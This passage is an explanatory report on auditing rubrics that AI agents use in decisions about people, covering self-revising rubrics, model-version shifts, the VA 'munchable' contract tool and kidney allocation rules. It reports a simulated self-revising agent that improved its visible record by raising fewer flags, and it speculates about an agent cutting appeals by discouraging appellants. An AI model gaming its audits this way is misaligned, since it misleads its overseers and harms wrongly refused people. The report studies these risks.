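
Chen and colleagues call the work a feasibility demonstration and say that three windows give an indication rather than a statistically significant result. They chose small, old models whose training had ended before the test period, so that the training data couldn't include prices from that period. Nobody traded real money. The simulation assumes that every order goes through at the opening price and that the agent's trades don't move the market. The seven months included a rally and a modest correction, but no long decline.

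SHARP is short for "Self-Evolving Human-Auditable Rubric Policy". The paper argues that a risk manager could read the rules, override some of them and see why each had changed. Neither the main text nor the appendices report testing this with people, so the claim rests on the format of the rules.

### A profitable rule may still be a bad rule

The changes to the rule on recent price movements are a reason not to treat profit as a justification. In the AI and technology sector, revision eventually reversed the rule, so a recent rise became a reason to expect another. In biotechnology, the discount shrank from 70% to 50% and applied only to favourable news about drug approvals after a move of more than 7%. In the consumer sector, the discount stayed, with an exception for stocks that had moved against good news. Chen and colleagues think the system discovered how each sector behaves, but they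 grant that what it learned may hold only for the period it learned from. The system chooses the best of up to six rubrics on the same validation month of about 21 trading days, so some of the winning rules will have won by luck.

In decisions about people, a rule that predicts the outcome can still be unacceptable. A lender's agent might find that borrowers from one neighbourhood default more often, and add a rule that lowers their scores. The rule could raise profits in every month of held-out data while penalising careful borrowers for where they live.

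Hardship grants have no profit figure, so the council would have to choose another measure, such as the number of successful appeals. An agent that revised its rubric to reduce that number could succeed by discouraging people from appealing.

### Is a short rubric easier to audit?

In *ARCANE*, Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026) try to measure how readable a learned rubric is, which the SHARP paper does not. In their system, a manager agent asks a stakeholder (simulated in the study) what the work should achieve, then writes a rubric for the agents that do it. The score is a weighted average of how well the work meets each criterion. Training rewards the manager when the work turns out well, and penalises it for burdening the stakeholder with questions and for choosing criteria that take a lot of resources to check.

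On 44 test tasks involving spreadsheets, reports and similar files, the best of eight attempts scored 0.74 on average with the learned rubrics, compared with 0.58 without a rubric and 0.81 with rubrics written by experts. To assess legibility, Masters and colleagues counted the criteria and the tokens (words or parts of words) in each criterion, and measured how evenly the weights were spread. The learned rubrics had about 12 criteria of 17 or 18 tokens each, much like the experts' rubrics. The researchers inspected the learned rubrics themselves and judged them auditable, but did not test this on users.

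Examples from Masters and colleagues show why length is a poor measure. For a task about assigning vendors to tables, the experts asked for "Evidence of contingencies for common risks (no-shows, power issues, last-minute changes)". The learned version was "Checks inclusion of contingency notes for expected operational risks". It omits the list of risks, although Masters and colleagues say that the shorter criteria lose no specificity. An auditor could use the experts' version to fault a plan that ignored power failures. Under the learned version, that would depend on whether the model classified power failures as "expected".

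The same goes for the council. "Substantial fall in income" is four words. "Latest monthly pay at least 15% below the median of the six payslips before the change" is 16 and would score worse on a token count, but two people checking the same payslips would reach the same answer. Extreme length is still a problem, because nobody can keep hundreds of interacting rules in mind. But a rubric can be short because its author left the hard decisions to the model, and even a short, clear rubric can contain the wrong criteria. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that their manager could learn criteria that merely correlate with good work.

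### Approving an edit

Suppose the council wants to adopt the 15% wording. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, a paper on credit agents that revise themselves, Akhtyamov (2026) lists what supervisors of financial models expect of any change: a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it. He proposes that such agents should edit only their instructions and how they use tools, never the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because people can compare two versions of a text line by line. A rubric also needs a named owner who answers for it between changes. The council's record might look like this.

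| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the hardship scheme |
| Reason | Successful appeal by an applicant refused with an 18% fall in income |
| Edit | "Substantial fall in income" becomes "latest monthly pay at least 15% below the median of the six payslips before the change" |
| Comparison | 400 past applications, decided under both versions |
| Approver | A manager who did not draft the edit |
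| Rollback | Complete copy of the previous version, and a list of all decisions made under the new one |

The comparison has to go case by case, because totals don't show which decisions changed. Suppose the old version grants 220 of the 400 applications and the new one 236. The council meant to be more generous, and an increase of 16 fits that aim, but it could be the result of 27 refusals becoming grants and 11 grants becoming refusals. Perhaps those 11 applicants had qualified only because the model measured their fall from a month with overtime, which using the median prevents. The council may be content with this, but it should read the 11 files before it decides.

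Akhtyamov simulated an automatic version of this check. His screening agent flags a company when a person with a certain kind of record, such as adverse press coverage, owns at least 25% of it. The regulator then reinterprets the rule, so the agent flags too many companies, and a program proposes edits. An edit must meet two conditions. If it corrects b of the n relevant cases and spoils c, the improvement is (b − c)/n, and the 95% confidence interval for that improvement must lie above zero. The edit must also spoil no more than 0.5% of all the cases the agent previously decided correctly.

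One proposal was to stop treating formal designations as grounds for a flag. Among 4,561 companies that the agent should have cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added four, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points that easily met the first condition. But the proposal failed the check because it would have made the agent wrong on 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases it had been deciding correctly, by clearing companies it should have flagged.

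Across 90 simulated runs, the check admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, none of which increased errors on a separate set of cases. Akhtyamov then replaced it with a simpler test that measured only whether an edit reduced the errors visible in recent cases. This test admitted 309 harmful edits, and in 49 of the 90 runs the final agent missed more than 10% of the companies it should have flagged. The simulated analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of the companies the agent had cleared. This made missed flags harder to see than false alarms, so the system improved its visible record by raising fewer flags.

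The simulation used invented data and no language model, and the correct repair was always among the options, so it can't show how good a model's proposals would be. But it was realistic in making some errors easier to see than others. A council that audits its payments will find grants it shouldn't have made but won't hear from most of the people it wrongly refused, so an agent that learned from those audits would learn to refuse more applicants.

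After a policy change, someone also has to decide the past cases again under the new policy before they can serve as a test. When Akhtyamov judged edits against decisions made under the old interpretation, the check rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct. The council would have the same problem if it counted its 27 new grants as errors because caseworkers had once refused those people.

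An independent approver is useful because the author of an edit, whether a person or a model, tends to test it on the cases that inspired it. In *Agent Gym* (2026), a model drafts rules from experts' corrections and checks whether each rule also catches cases it wasn't meant for. No rule takes effect until a person approves it, and the system stores who approved it, when, and for which cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) allows a model to review edits only in an advisory role, and the model cannot approve an edit that fixed, mechanical checks have rejected. SHARP's experiments had no human approver, though its developers say a live system would need human review every quarter.

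Even a careful comparison tests only the cases it includes. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that edits to a rubric can pass validation on a benchmark and still shift judgments on other data. The council's new wording refers to payslips, which self-employed people don't have. If its 400 past applications all came from employees, the comparison would show no problem, and the first self-employed applicant would fail the income criterion. The council also needs to test cases chosen because the edit might go wrong on them. Akhtyamov points out that his separate set had a similar weakness. It came from the same stream of cases as the set used for the check, so a clean result was to be expected.

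Restoring the old text is easy, but it doesn't help anyone refused in the meantime. Each decision record therefore has to include the system version, meaning the exact combination of rubric text, model, prompt, tools and code in use at the time. The council can then find and reopen the decisions made under a bad edit.

The law gives organisations some reason to set limits on self-revision in advance. The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the main duties apply from December 2027. Akhtyamov reads Article 43(4) to mean that a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantially modified if its provider determined and documented the changes at the initial assessment. US bank regulators replaced their model-risk guidance in April 2026, and the new version doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

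### A new model under the same text

Moving to a newer model could change the council's decisions even if its rubric stayed the same, and comparing versions of the rubric wouldn't reveal why. Akhtyamov counts this among the threats his design doesn't cover, since its log records the organisation's edits but not changes made by the company that supplies the model.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, measured how large the effect can be. He gave 20 models the same scientific papers, then under review for a conference, and the conference's review form. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the main sample of 24 papers on the accepting side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% there. Of the 22 papers compared across the two versions, 15 moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. Running the same version twice changed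 the result for only one paper, so chance doesn't explain the gap. On 183 papers drawn at random, the share rated on the accepting side fell by 52 percentage points.

Human reviewers favored acceptance 31% of the time in the main sample, so one version was much more generous than people and the other much harsher. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't help. The older version's acceptance rate rose to 92%, and the newer one's stayed at 12%. The two versions agreed more on rankings than on verdicts. On a further 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. The change would therefore affect a scheme with a fixed pass mark far more than one that funds the top 50 applicants.

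Adding up the points in code would not fully prevent this, because Guo found that part of the change occurs in the criticisms, before scoring. He removed the scores from the reviews and asked a model from another company to rate the remaining criticisms. It put more than a third of the older version's reviews on the accepting side, and 1% of the newer version's. The newer version lists more faults, so its total would still be lower if code did the adding. The paper-review form leaves "good enough" almost undefined. I would not expect a swing of that size on "has dependants", but "reasonable alternative support" is closer to the reviewers' task.

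Newer models aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three models score the same research proposals. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and keep them, so the researchers could be sure that only the model had changed. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, and switching to it replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%. The figure was 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral-Small. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific explanation for each, so anyone checking only the explanations would have missed the problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that all five version changes altered how severely the models marked.

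Higher average accuracy doesn't protect the individual applicant either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether search results answer a query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 overall, yet it got 5.7% of the cases wrong that the older version had got right. For nearly all the model families, such reversals were much more common with a rubric-based prompt than with a plain one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs of these reversals and found none that works everywhere, so the council has to rerun its own cases to see which ones change.

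Zhang and Yang propose an inexpensive trial of about 200 calls to the models before an organisation switches from one to another, using cases whose merits are already known. If the new model's scores have all moved by a similar amount, the organisation can adjust its threshold. If the order of the cases has changed, it has to score them again, because adjusting the threshold won't restore the old order. If the scores have bunched together, it shouldn't use the model for this task. The trial has to use the organisation's own kind of case, since the new Mistral failed on research proposals but could still tell good computer code from bad.

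The council can ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed between planned switches, and can run the same few dozen applications through it every week to detect unannounced changes. Returning to an earlier version may be harder, because the council can store the old rubric but the old model usually sits on the supplier's computers. If the supplier withdraws that model, the council can no longer use it to rerun an application whose refusal is disputed.

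## What can an auditor find by reading the rubric?

Reading the rubric is the easiest way to check an agent. The auditor needs only the text, so she can read it before the agent has decided any cases or after the supplier has withdrawn the model. Many mistakes are visible in the text, and the original wording of the council's hardship rubric contains most of the common ones.

### Defects in the hardship rubric

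The rubric leaves "dependants" undefined, along with the more obvious "substantial" and "reasonable". "Dependants" clearly covers a four-year-old who lives with the applicant, but it is unclear whether it covers a 19-year-old away at university or a mother abroad to whom the applicant sends £100 a month. A word needs a definition if two caseworkers can reach opposite answers on the same file and both defend them from the text.

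The criteria don't contradict each other, but the guidance notes that organisations add over time can. Suppose that under one note the model must ignore help from relatives because it is rarely dependable, and under a later note it must count regular payments from anyone. Both notes apply to an applicant whose sister sends her £200 a month. As He and colleagues point out, American courts have a canon that when two provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, neither takes effect. Unless the council supplies a similar rule, the model will follow one note or the other, and perhaps not the same one each time.

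To find missing cases, the auditor has to think about the people who might need the scheme. The rubric counts a fall in income in an applicant's favour, so someone who has been poor for years can qualify only by meeting every other criterion, and without dependants she can't qualify at all. The same is true of someone whose income is steady but who now has to pay for a carer. The council may have meant the scheme only for sudden losses of income, which the auditor can't determine from the text but now knows to ask about.

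Double counting occurs when one fact earns points under two headings. If the model counts wages as "support", someone who loses her job can earn points for both the fall in income and the lack of support, and reach the threshold through a single event. If the council later added a point for single parents, it would count the same children twice.

Some criteria are proxies for protected traits, such as ethnicity or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. They sort people by the trait without mentioning it. "Lives in the local area" is fairly harmless, but if the council changed it to "has lived in the local area for five years", it would exclude most people who immigrated recently. The Burgess parole scale, by contrast, penalised recent immigrants openly. An auditor can suspect a proxy from reading the rubric, but needs figures on who applies and who gets refused to confirm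 it.

Thresholds are easy to spot and often lack a recorded reason. The rubric gives no reason why a bill due in 30 days earns a point and one due in 31 days doesn't, or why the pass mark is five. The auditor can still work out the effect of changing the pass mark. Lowering it to four would admit people who meet only two criteria, either a substantial fall in income and an urgent bill, or dependants and no other support. Raising it to six would cut the successful combinations from seven to four. If nobody at the council can explain why a parent with no other support should get nothing, the pass mark is probably arbitrary.

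Finally, the auditor should check whether the application form collects the information the criteria require. Suppose the agent must decide whether an applicant has alternative support, but the form asks only for payslips, a tenancy agreement and a letter about the children. The agent will have to guess whether she has savings or a brother who could support her.

### The contracts marked "munchable"

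Several of these defects appeared together in a prompt used on the contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for veterans. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had at least 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, and wrote a tool to sort them. He had no experience in health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day, using AI to write some of the code. The fullest account is ProPublica's June 2025 investigation, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, and its companion articles. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* explains that a source gave the reporters the code and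 some of its early results, so they could compare what Lavingia had asked for with what the tool produced.

The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice. The model first extracted facts such as the supplier and the total value, then classified the contract by whether it was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Contracts for direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, were not munchable, and neither were "necessary consultants" whose work the VA couldn't bring in-house. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" were munchable, as were services that VA employees could easily take over and anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Long lists of examples and exceptions followed these criteria.

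Much of what was wrong is visible in the wording. Lavingia did not define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultants" or DEI. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, noticed a line instructing the model to distinguish clinical from psychosocial support without indicating which to keep. The lists also overlap, since "healthcare technology management" is munchable and "maintenance of critical medical equipment" is not, although one contract could fit both descriptions. Recruitment appears as a reason to cancel in three places. In a points system that would be double counting, but nobody can tell what the repetition does in a prompt just by reading it. All the corrections "based on past analysis errors" push the model towards cancelling more. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably found an earlier version not aggressive enough.

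A more serious defect was in the code, where a short expression in the prompt template cut off each contract after 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract. The prompt included an instruction to consider whether maintenance prices were reasonable, but the opening pages of a contract contain little detail, and the model had no information about normal prices. Someone given only the English sentences would have assumed that the model received the whole contract.

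The outputs contained errors that nobody could have predicted in detail by reading the prompt. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases had the right figures. It mentioned direct patient care in nearly all its justifications, and in a third it claimed that VA staff could do the work. The DEI criterion hardly mattered, probably because the first few pages of a contract seldom mention DEI. The prompt contains dozens of lines, and only the results showed that two of the vaguest accounted for most of the decisions.

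| Contract flagged | The model's justification | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service for VA offices | Several layers removed from clinical care, and staff could probably do it | The VA needs an internet connection |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts | No evidence of clinical support; the model had entered "not found" for every fact | Staff use the lifts to move patients, and the contract calls them critical safety devices |
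| Compliance work on medical records and billing | Essential, but a "soft service" rather than patient care | The prompt exempts audits of billing compliance |

Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes and told ProPublica that he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He blamed the errors partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said that VA staff had later corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended "without human review". The VA's press secretary said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before any cancellation. The tool therefore advised people rather than cancelling contracts itself.

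It is unclear how thorough the reviews were. Employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. His tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The tool's verdict may not have been the reason for those cancellations. Democratic senators called for a federal investigation.

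An auditor has to know the organisation to notice another flaw, which didn't appear in the prompt or the outputs. Cancelling a service because employees can take it over makes sense only if there are enough employees, and the VA had a hiring freeze and a goal of cutting about 80,000 jobs.

Publishing the prompt helped some of those affected. Lavingia writes that Musk agreed to let him release the code, and that VA contractors then contacted him to find out why they had lost their contracts or how to keep them.

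### Three questions to ask of a rubric

Lavingia wrote his first version in a hurry. Rubrics that specialists write slowly and review tend to have fewer visible defects, at least in the one case where researchers have counted them. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *Claw-Eval*, a test of AI agents with 300 tasks, such as sorting email, reproducing a web page from a video and advising a client on tax. They had two doctoral students in computer science audit the rubrics for 180 of these tasks. The students read each task, its rubric and the evidence available to the grader, and answered three questions.

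| Question | Equivalent for the hardship grant | Rubrics that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rubric fit what the task should measure? | Do the points measure hardship, or only a recent change? | 94.4% |
| Does it cover the key conditions for success? | Can someone who has been poor for years qualify? | 96.1% |
| Does the grader receive the evidence that the criteria need? | Does the agent see anything about savings? | 97.2% |

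Most of the remaining problems were unclear boundaries for partial credit and criteria that could have stated their scope more explicitly. Results were slightly worse for tasks with images, video or code, where 92% of the rubrics passed on fit and on coverage.

The high scores are unsurprising, because a second author had reviewed each rubric and the team had tried the tasks on several models before release. The auditors' training also limited what they could notice, since a missing condition in a labour law or clinical pharmacy task may be obvious only to a lawyer or a pharmacist. These rubrics grade agents, whereas this report concerns rubrics that agents apply. Ten of the 180 didn't fit their task, so high scores across the set don't show that a council's only rubric fits its task.

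The three questions are a sensible minimum for the hardship scheme, but an auditor who asked only these could miss an arbitrary pass mark, a fact counted twice or a five-year residence rule. A rubric can have any of these faults and still fit its purpose, cover the main conditions and use available evidence.

### Vagueness that drafting can't remove

Even if the council fixes everything the auditor has found, some vagueness will remain. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to familiar cases and uncertainly at the edges. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Defining "vehicle" moves the difficulty to the words in the definition. Better drafting can't fully solve this, because lawmakers can't foresee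 every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When the council wrote "lives in the local area", it had no view about a woman staying with friends after fleeing her home, so the auditor can't find one by rereading the rubric.

Precision isn't always worth the effort, either. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content is settled later by whoever judges the case. "A fall of at least 15%" is a rule, and "a substantial fall" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply, so a rule is more likely to be worth writing when the same question comes up often. People can also plan around a rule more easily. But rules include some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should include. A 15% rule would give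 three points to someone whose monthly pay falls from £9,000 to £7,600, and none to someone whose pay falls from £900 to £790.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily turn a standard into a rule. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is fixed. The council could write two pages of factors for judging whether a fall is substantial and still leave the answer to whoever decides the case.

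Language models change the trade-off that Kaplow describes. A caseworker needs time to judge whether a fall is "substantial", whereas a model can do it quickly and at little expense, so the council may see little reason to write a rule. But applicants still can't predict the result, and the auditor has to find out how the model applies the word. The income question comes up in every application, which is a good reason to set a numerical threshold. What counts as "reasonable" support varies so much between families that the council might do better to keep the standard and send doubtful files to a caseworker.

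### Measuring how far readings differ

The auditor also needs to know which vague words lead to disagreement in practice. He et al. measured this by giving several interpreters the same rule and the same case and computing the entropy of their answers. If a share p answer "yes" and the rest "no", the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If five models read the file of the applicant with the 18% fall and one dissents, the entropy is 0.72. If they split three to two, it is 0.97.

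In the main test, five open-weight models judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules, which the researchers had adapted from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was more than 85%. Some of this disagreement could come from model error rather than ambiguity in the rules, and the measure doesn't separate the two.

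How broadly the models read a rule could also vary with the rule. In the cases He and colleagues looked at, a narrow reading, which keeps to the words, gave the opposite verdict from a broad reading, which follows the rule's purpose. All five models tended towards the broad reading overall, but most tended towards the narrow one for a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. A council can't assume that a model which reads "dependants" broadly will also read "support" broadly.

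One remedy is to tell every model how to interpret the rule, without rewriting the rule itself. He and colleagues adapted 12 strategies from the principles that judges use to interpret statutes, and tried them on the five rules that divided the models most. The models generally disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no strategy. But how much the strategies helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

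The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model proposes new wordings, another interprets each in 12 different ways, and the system keeps the wording that produces the least disagreement. He and colleagues also trained a model to do the rewriting, penalizing it for straying too far from the original text. On 5,000 new conversations, the average entropy of five rules fell from a range of 0.27 to 0.41 to below 0.1.

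At least one of those rules became clearer partly because it required less. The original required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and the revision only required them not to "promote or condone" it. A reply that never mentions torture satisfies the revision. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. However, He and colleagues accept that rewriting can alter a rule slightly and doesn't guarantee that it still matches its author's intention. The council could get almost perfect agreement by replacing "substantial fall in income" with "any fall in income", but it would then give points to everyone who had lost an hour's overtime. The rewriting also relied on one model's 12 readings, so others may still disagree about wording that is clear to that model. The rules in these tests governed chatbot replies, not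 decisions about people.

### Reviewing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

When a computer applies rules literally, the auditor gets more from reading them. A study of kidney transplants from October 2026 shows how much.

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States never reached a patient. The organisations that place them offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. Because the kidney deteriorates while they do this, they sometimes depart from this order to find someone who will take it quickly. This can save a kidney, but it is unfair to the patients they pass over. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system to advise when to depart from the order.

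The system uses past records to learn rules that predict whether a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers treat keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence as twice as bad as leaving the sequence unnecessarily. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected loss is 1 − p for keeping to the sequence and 0.5p for leaving it, so the system should leave the sequence when p is below two-thirds. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for p, and the system acts on the rule only if the whole interval lies above or below two-thirds. It also requires that two sets of rules, one from a decision tree and one from a larger collection of trees, agree, or that one gives an answer while the other abstains.

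These rules settled 93.5% of the decisions on 21,574 test kidneys, and an opaque model decided the rest in place of human reviewers. The combined system matched the historical outcomes 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the opaque model alone, so using readable rules reduced accuracy only slightly.

The settled decisions rest on 113 rules. Pollack and colleagues propose that clinicians review those rules instead of every organ, and give each rule one of three outcomes:

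- **Decide:** keep the rule's recommendation because it agrees with the medical evidence.
- **Defer:** send the kidneys it covers to a person because the evidence is mixed or insufficient.
- **Deviate:** consider the opposite action because new research or policy casts doubt on past practice.

In a trial review, an agent based on GPT-6 assigned 62 rules to "decide", 43 to "defer" and eight to "deviate". Pollack and colleagues asked it to find 10 to 20 papers and encouraged it to choose "decide" and "deviate" freely, but gave it no search terms and no method for rating evidence. The agent chose 20 documents and developed its own criteria for sorting the rules. It wrote individual reasons for the eight deviations and several deferrals, and assigned outcomes to the remaining rules in groups. The trial shows that such a review is feasible, but not that the 62 rules assigned to "decide" are medically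 sound. Pollack and colleagues leave clinical validation to future work.

The deviations are the best argument for reading rules as well as measuring their accuracy. One rule recommends leaving the sequence for kidneys with a good overall quality score if the donor's creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys work poorly, was above 3.765 mg/dL and the record doesn't give lack of oxygen as the cause of death. The rule describes past decisions accurately, since only an estimated 16% to 53% of such kidneys were accepted within 100 offers. But recent studies suggest that acute kidney injury in the donor doesn't necessarily make a transplant less likely to last, so doctors may have been refusing good organs. The rule would still score well on an accuracy test because it predicts those refusals.

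The agent's argument has a gap, however, because the studies concern how long transplanted kidneys last, while the rule predicts whether anyone will accept them. If doctors keep refusing such kidneys, returning them to the sequence will waste more of them. Pollack and colleagues make this point about a similar rule. That rule applies only if the donor's state is not recorded as California, a condition that any reader can question without medical training. They also mention a learned condition about donors less than 65 cm tall, which may be a proxy for age.

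After reviewing the rules, people would still need to review some kidneys individually. The rules left 1,393 kidneys undecided, and another 2,710 would go to human reviewers if the agent's recommendations stood. Together these make up about 19% of the total, so reviewing them would be far less work than examining every kidney.

### How the model will interpret the words

A clinician who approves the creatinine rule knows which recorded readings it will cover, but a council can't know which applicants will meet the test of "no reasonable alternative support" when it approves that phrase. By reading the rubric, the auditor can point out that the phrase is undefined and list what it might mean. She has to run cases through the agent to find out whether the model will count the sister's loans, or whether it will count them when the applicant writes "my sister is helping me" and ignore them when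 she writes "I owe my sister £600".

Clear wording makes unexpected decisions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Ye and colleagues compared their full grading system, which checks agents' actions against system logs, with a plain model acting as judge. The model could read the safety rules but missed 44% of the violations that the full system found. The list of exempt audits was among the most specific parts of the VA prompt, but the model using that prompt still flagged many audit and compliance contracts. A firm that audited medical billing could have read the prompt, found its own work on the list, and wrongly concluded that its contract was safe.

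## Does the model's decision follow from the rubric's criteria?

The firm that audited medical billing got the wrong result under a clear exemption, but a wrong result alone isn't enough to tell which step failed. The same is true of the hardship grant, where an applicant who has two children and whose income has halved should score 3 + 2 = 5 points. If the agent refuses her, it may have misjudged a criterion, for instance by missing the children because her letter gives only their first names. It may have judged both criteria correctly and then returned a verdict that doesn't match them. Or it may have been influenced by something outside the rubric, such as her spelling.

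These failures need different fixes. A clearer definition or better documents may correct the judgment on dependants, and code can make the verdict match the points. The influence of spelling is harder to catch because it can change how the model judges a criterion. If poor spelling makes the model less likely to call a fall in income "substantial", the record will show an ordinary "unmet" and a correct total. To detect this, the auditor has to correct the spelling, run the application again and see whether the judgment changes.

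A mismatch between criteria and decision is the easiest of these problems to detect if the rubric sets the weights and the agent records its judgment on each criterion. The auditor can then recalculate each total and list the cases where the decision doesn't match it. But many rubrics only list considerations and leave the overall judgment to the agent, so the auditor has no correct total to compare with the decision.

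### Schematic adherence

For rubrics of this kind, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, propose a statistical check called schematic adherence. It measures how well a model's overall verdicts can be predicted from the same model's scores on the separate criteria. If a model scores each case on k criteria, f₁ to fₖ, and also gives an overall verdict o, a linear regression finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the verdicts:

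o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + error

A second regression adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. The squares allow for a criterion that matters more at one end of its scale, and the products allow for criteria that reinforce or weaken each other. For each regression, R² is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the verdicts' squared distances from their average. An R² of 1 means the criterion scores reproduce every verdict, and an R² of 0 means they predict the verdicts no better than their average does. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values.

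Suppose the council asks a model for yes-or-no judgments on income and dependants, plus an overall mark out of 10, but sets no weights. Eight people apply, two for each combination of answers. In each pair, one letter is clumsy and the other is polished.

| Substantial fall in income | Dependants | Mark, clumsy letter | Mark, polished letter | Linear prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
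| No | Yes | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

The best linear rule starts at 1.5 and adds 4 for income and 2 for dependants. The average mark is 4.5, and the squared distances from it total 50. The linear rule's squared errors total 10, so its R² is 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. The fuller regression starts at 2 and adds 3 for income, 1 for dependants and 2 more for having both. Its squared terms make no difference here, because a yes counts as 1 and 1² is 1. It predicts 2, 3, 5 and 8 and is wrong by one mark each time, so its R² is 1 − 8/50 = 0.84.

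The unexplained share of the variance is therefore 1 − 0.84, or 16%. In this example, all of it comes from the quality of the writing, which the rubric doesn't mention. But R² could have been the same if the model had added or subtracted a mark at random. An auditor who sees only a low R² can't tell a hidden preference from noise, so she also needs to run each application several times to see how much its mark varies.

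The fuller regression always fits at least as well as the linear one on the same data, because setting its extra weights to zero gives the linear one. With few cases, it can also fit random variation. If only four people had applied, one for each combination, its four weights would have matched the four marks perfectly even if the model had chosen the marks at random. An auditor with a small sample should fit the regression on some cases and measure the errors on others.

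### From 0.10 to 0.74

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested their measure on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. In one pass, a judge model compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then considers how much each criterion should count for the subject, and gives an overall verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

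| Model acting as judge | R², linear | R², fuller | Unexplained by the fuller regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

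*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites the 2025 study for an adherence range of 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. The 0.10 applies to DeepSeek with its reasoning switched off, and the figure nearly triples with reasoning on. All four models are now old, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a council would find with a current model.

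The 2026 paper goes too far in attributing the unexplained part to factors outside the rubric, and not only because of noise. The instructions asked the models to decide how much each criterion should count for the subject at hand. A model that gave more weight to safety in medical questions and to style in requests for poems would be following those instructions, but a regression with one set of weights for all questions would count some of that variation as unexplained. The researchers' software also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a verdict from a model's output, regardless of how the model had combined its scores.

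Summarising the results can hide low adherence. Arena-Hard Auto uses the verdicts to rank chatbots, with a method similar to chess ratings. After this step, the linear regression explained 99.8% of the variation, and the fuller regression explained all of it. A council that checked only averages could also miss low adherence. Districts whose applicants score more points might receive more grants, as the rubric implies, even if many individual applicants got decisions that didn't match their own scores.

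### How a perfect rule can score 0.70

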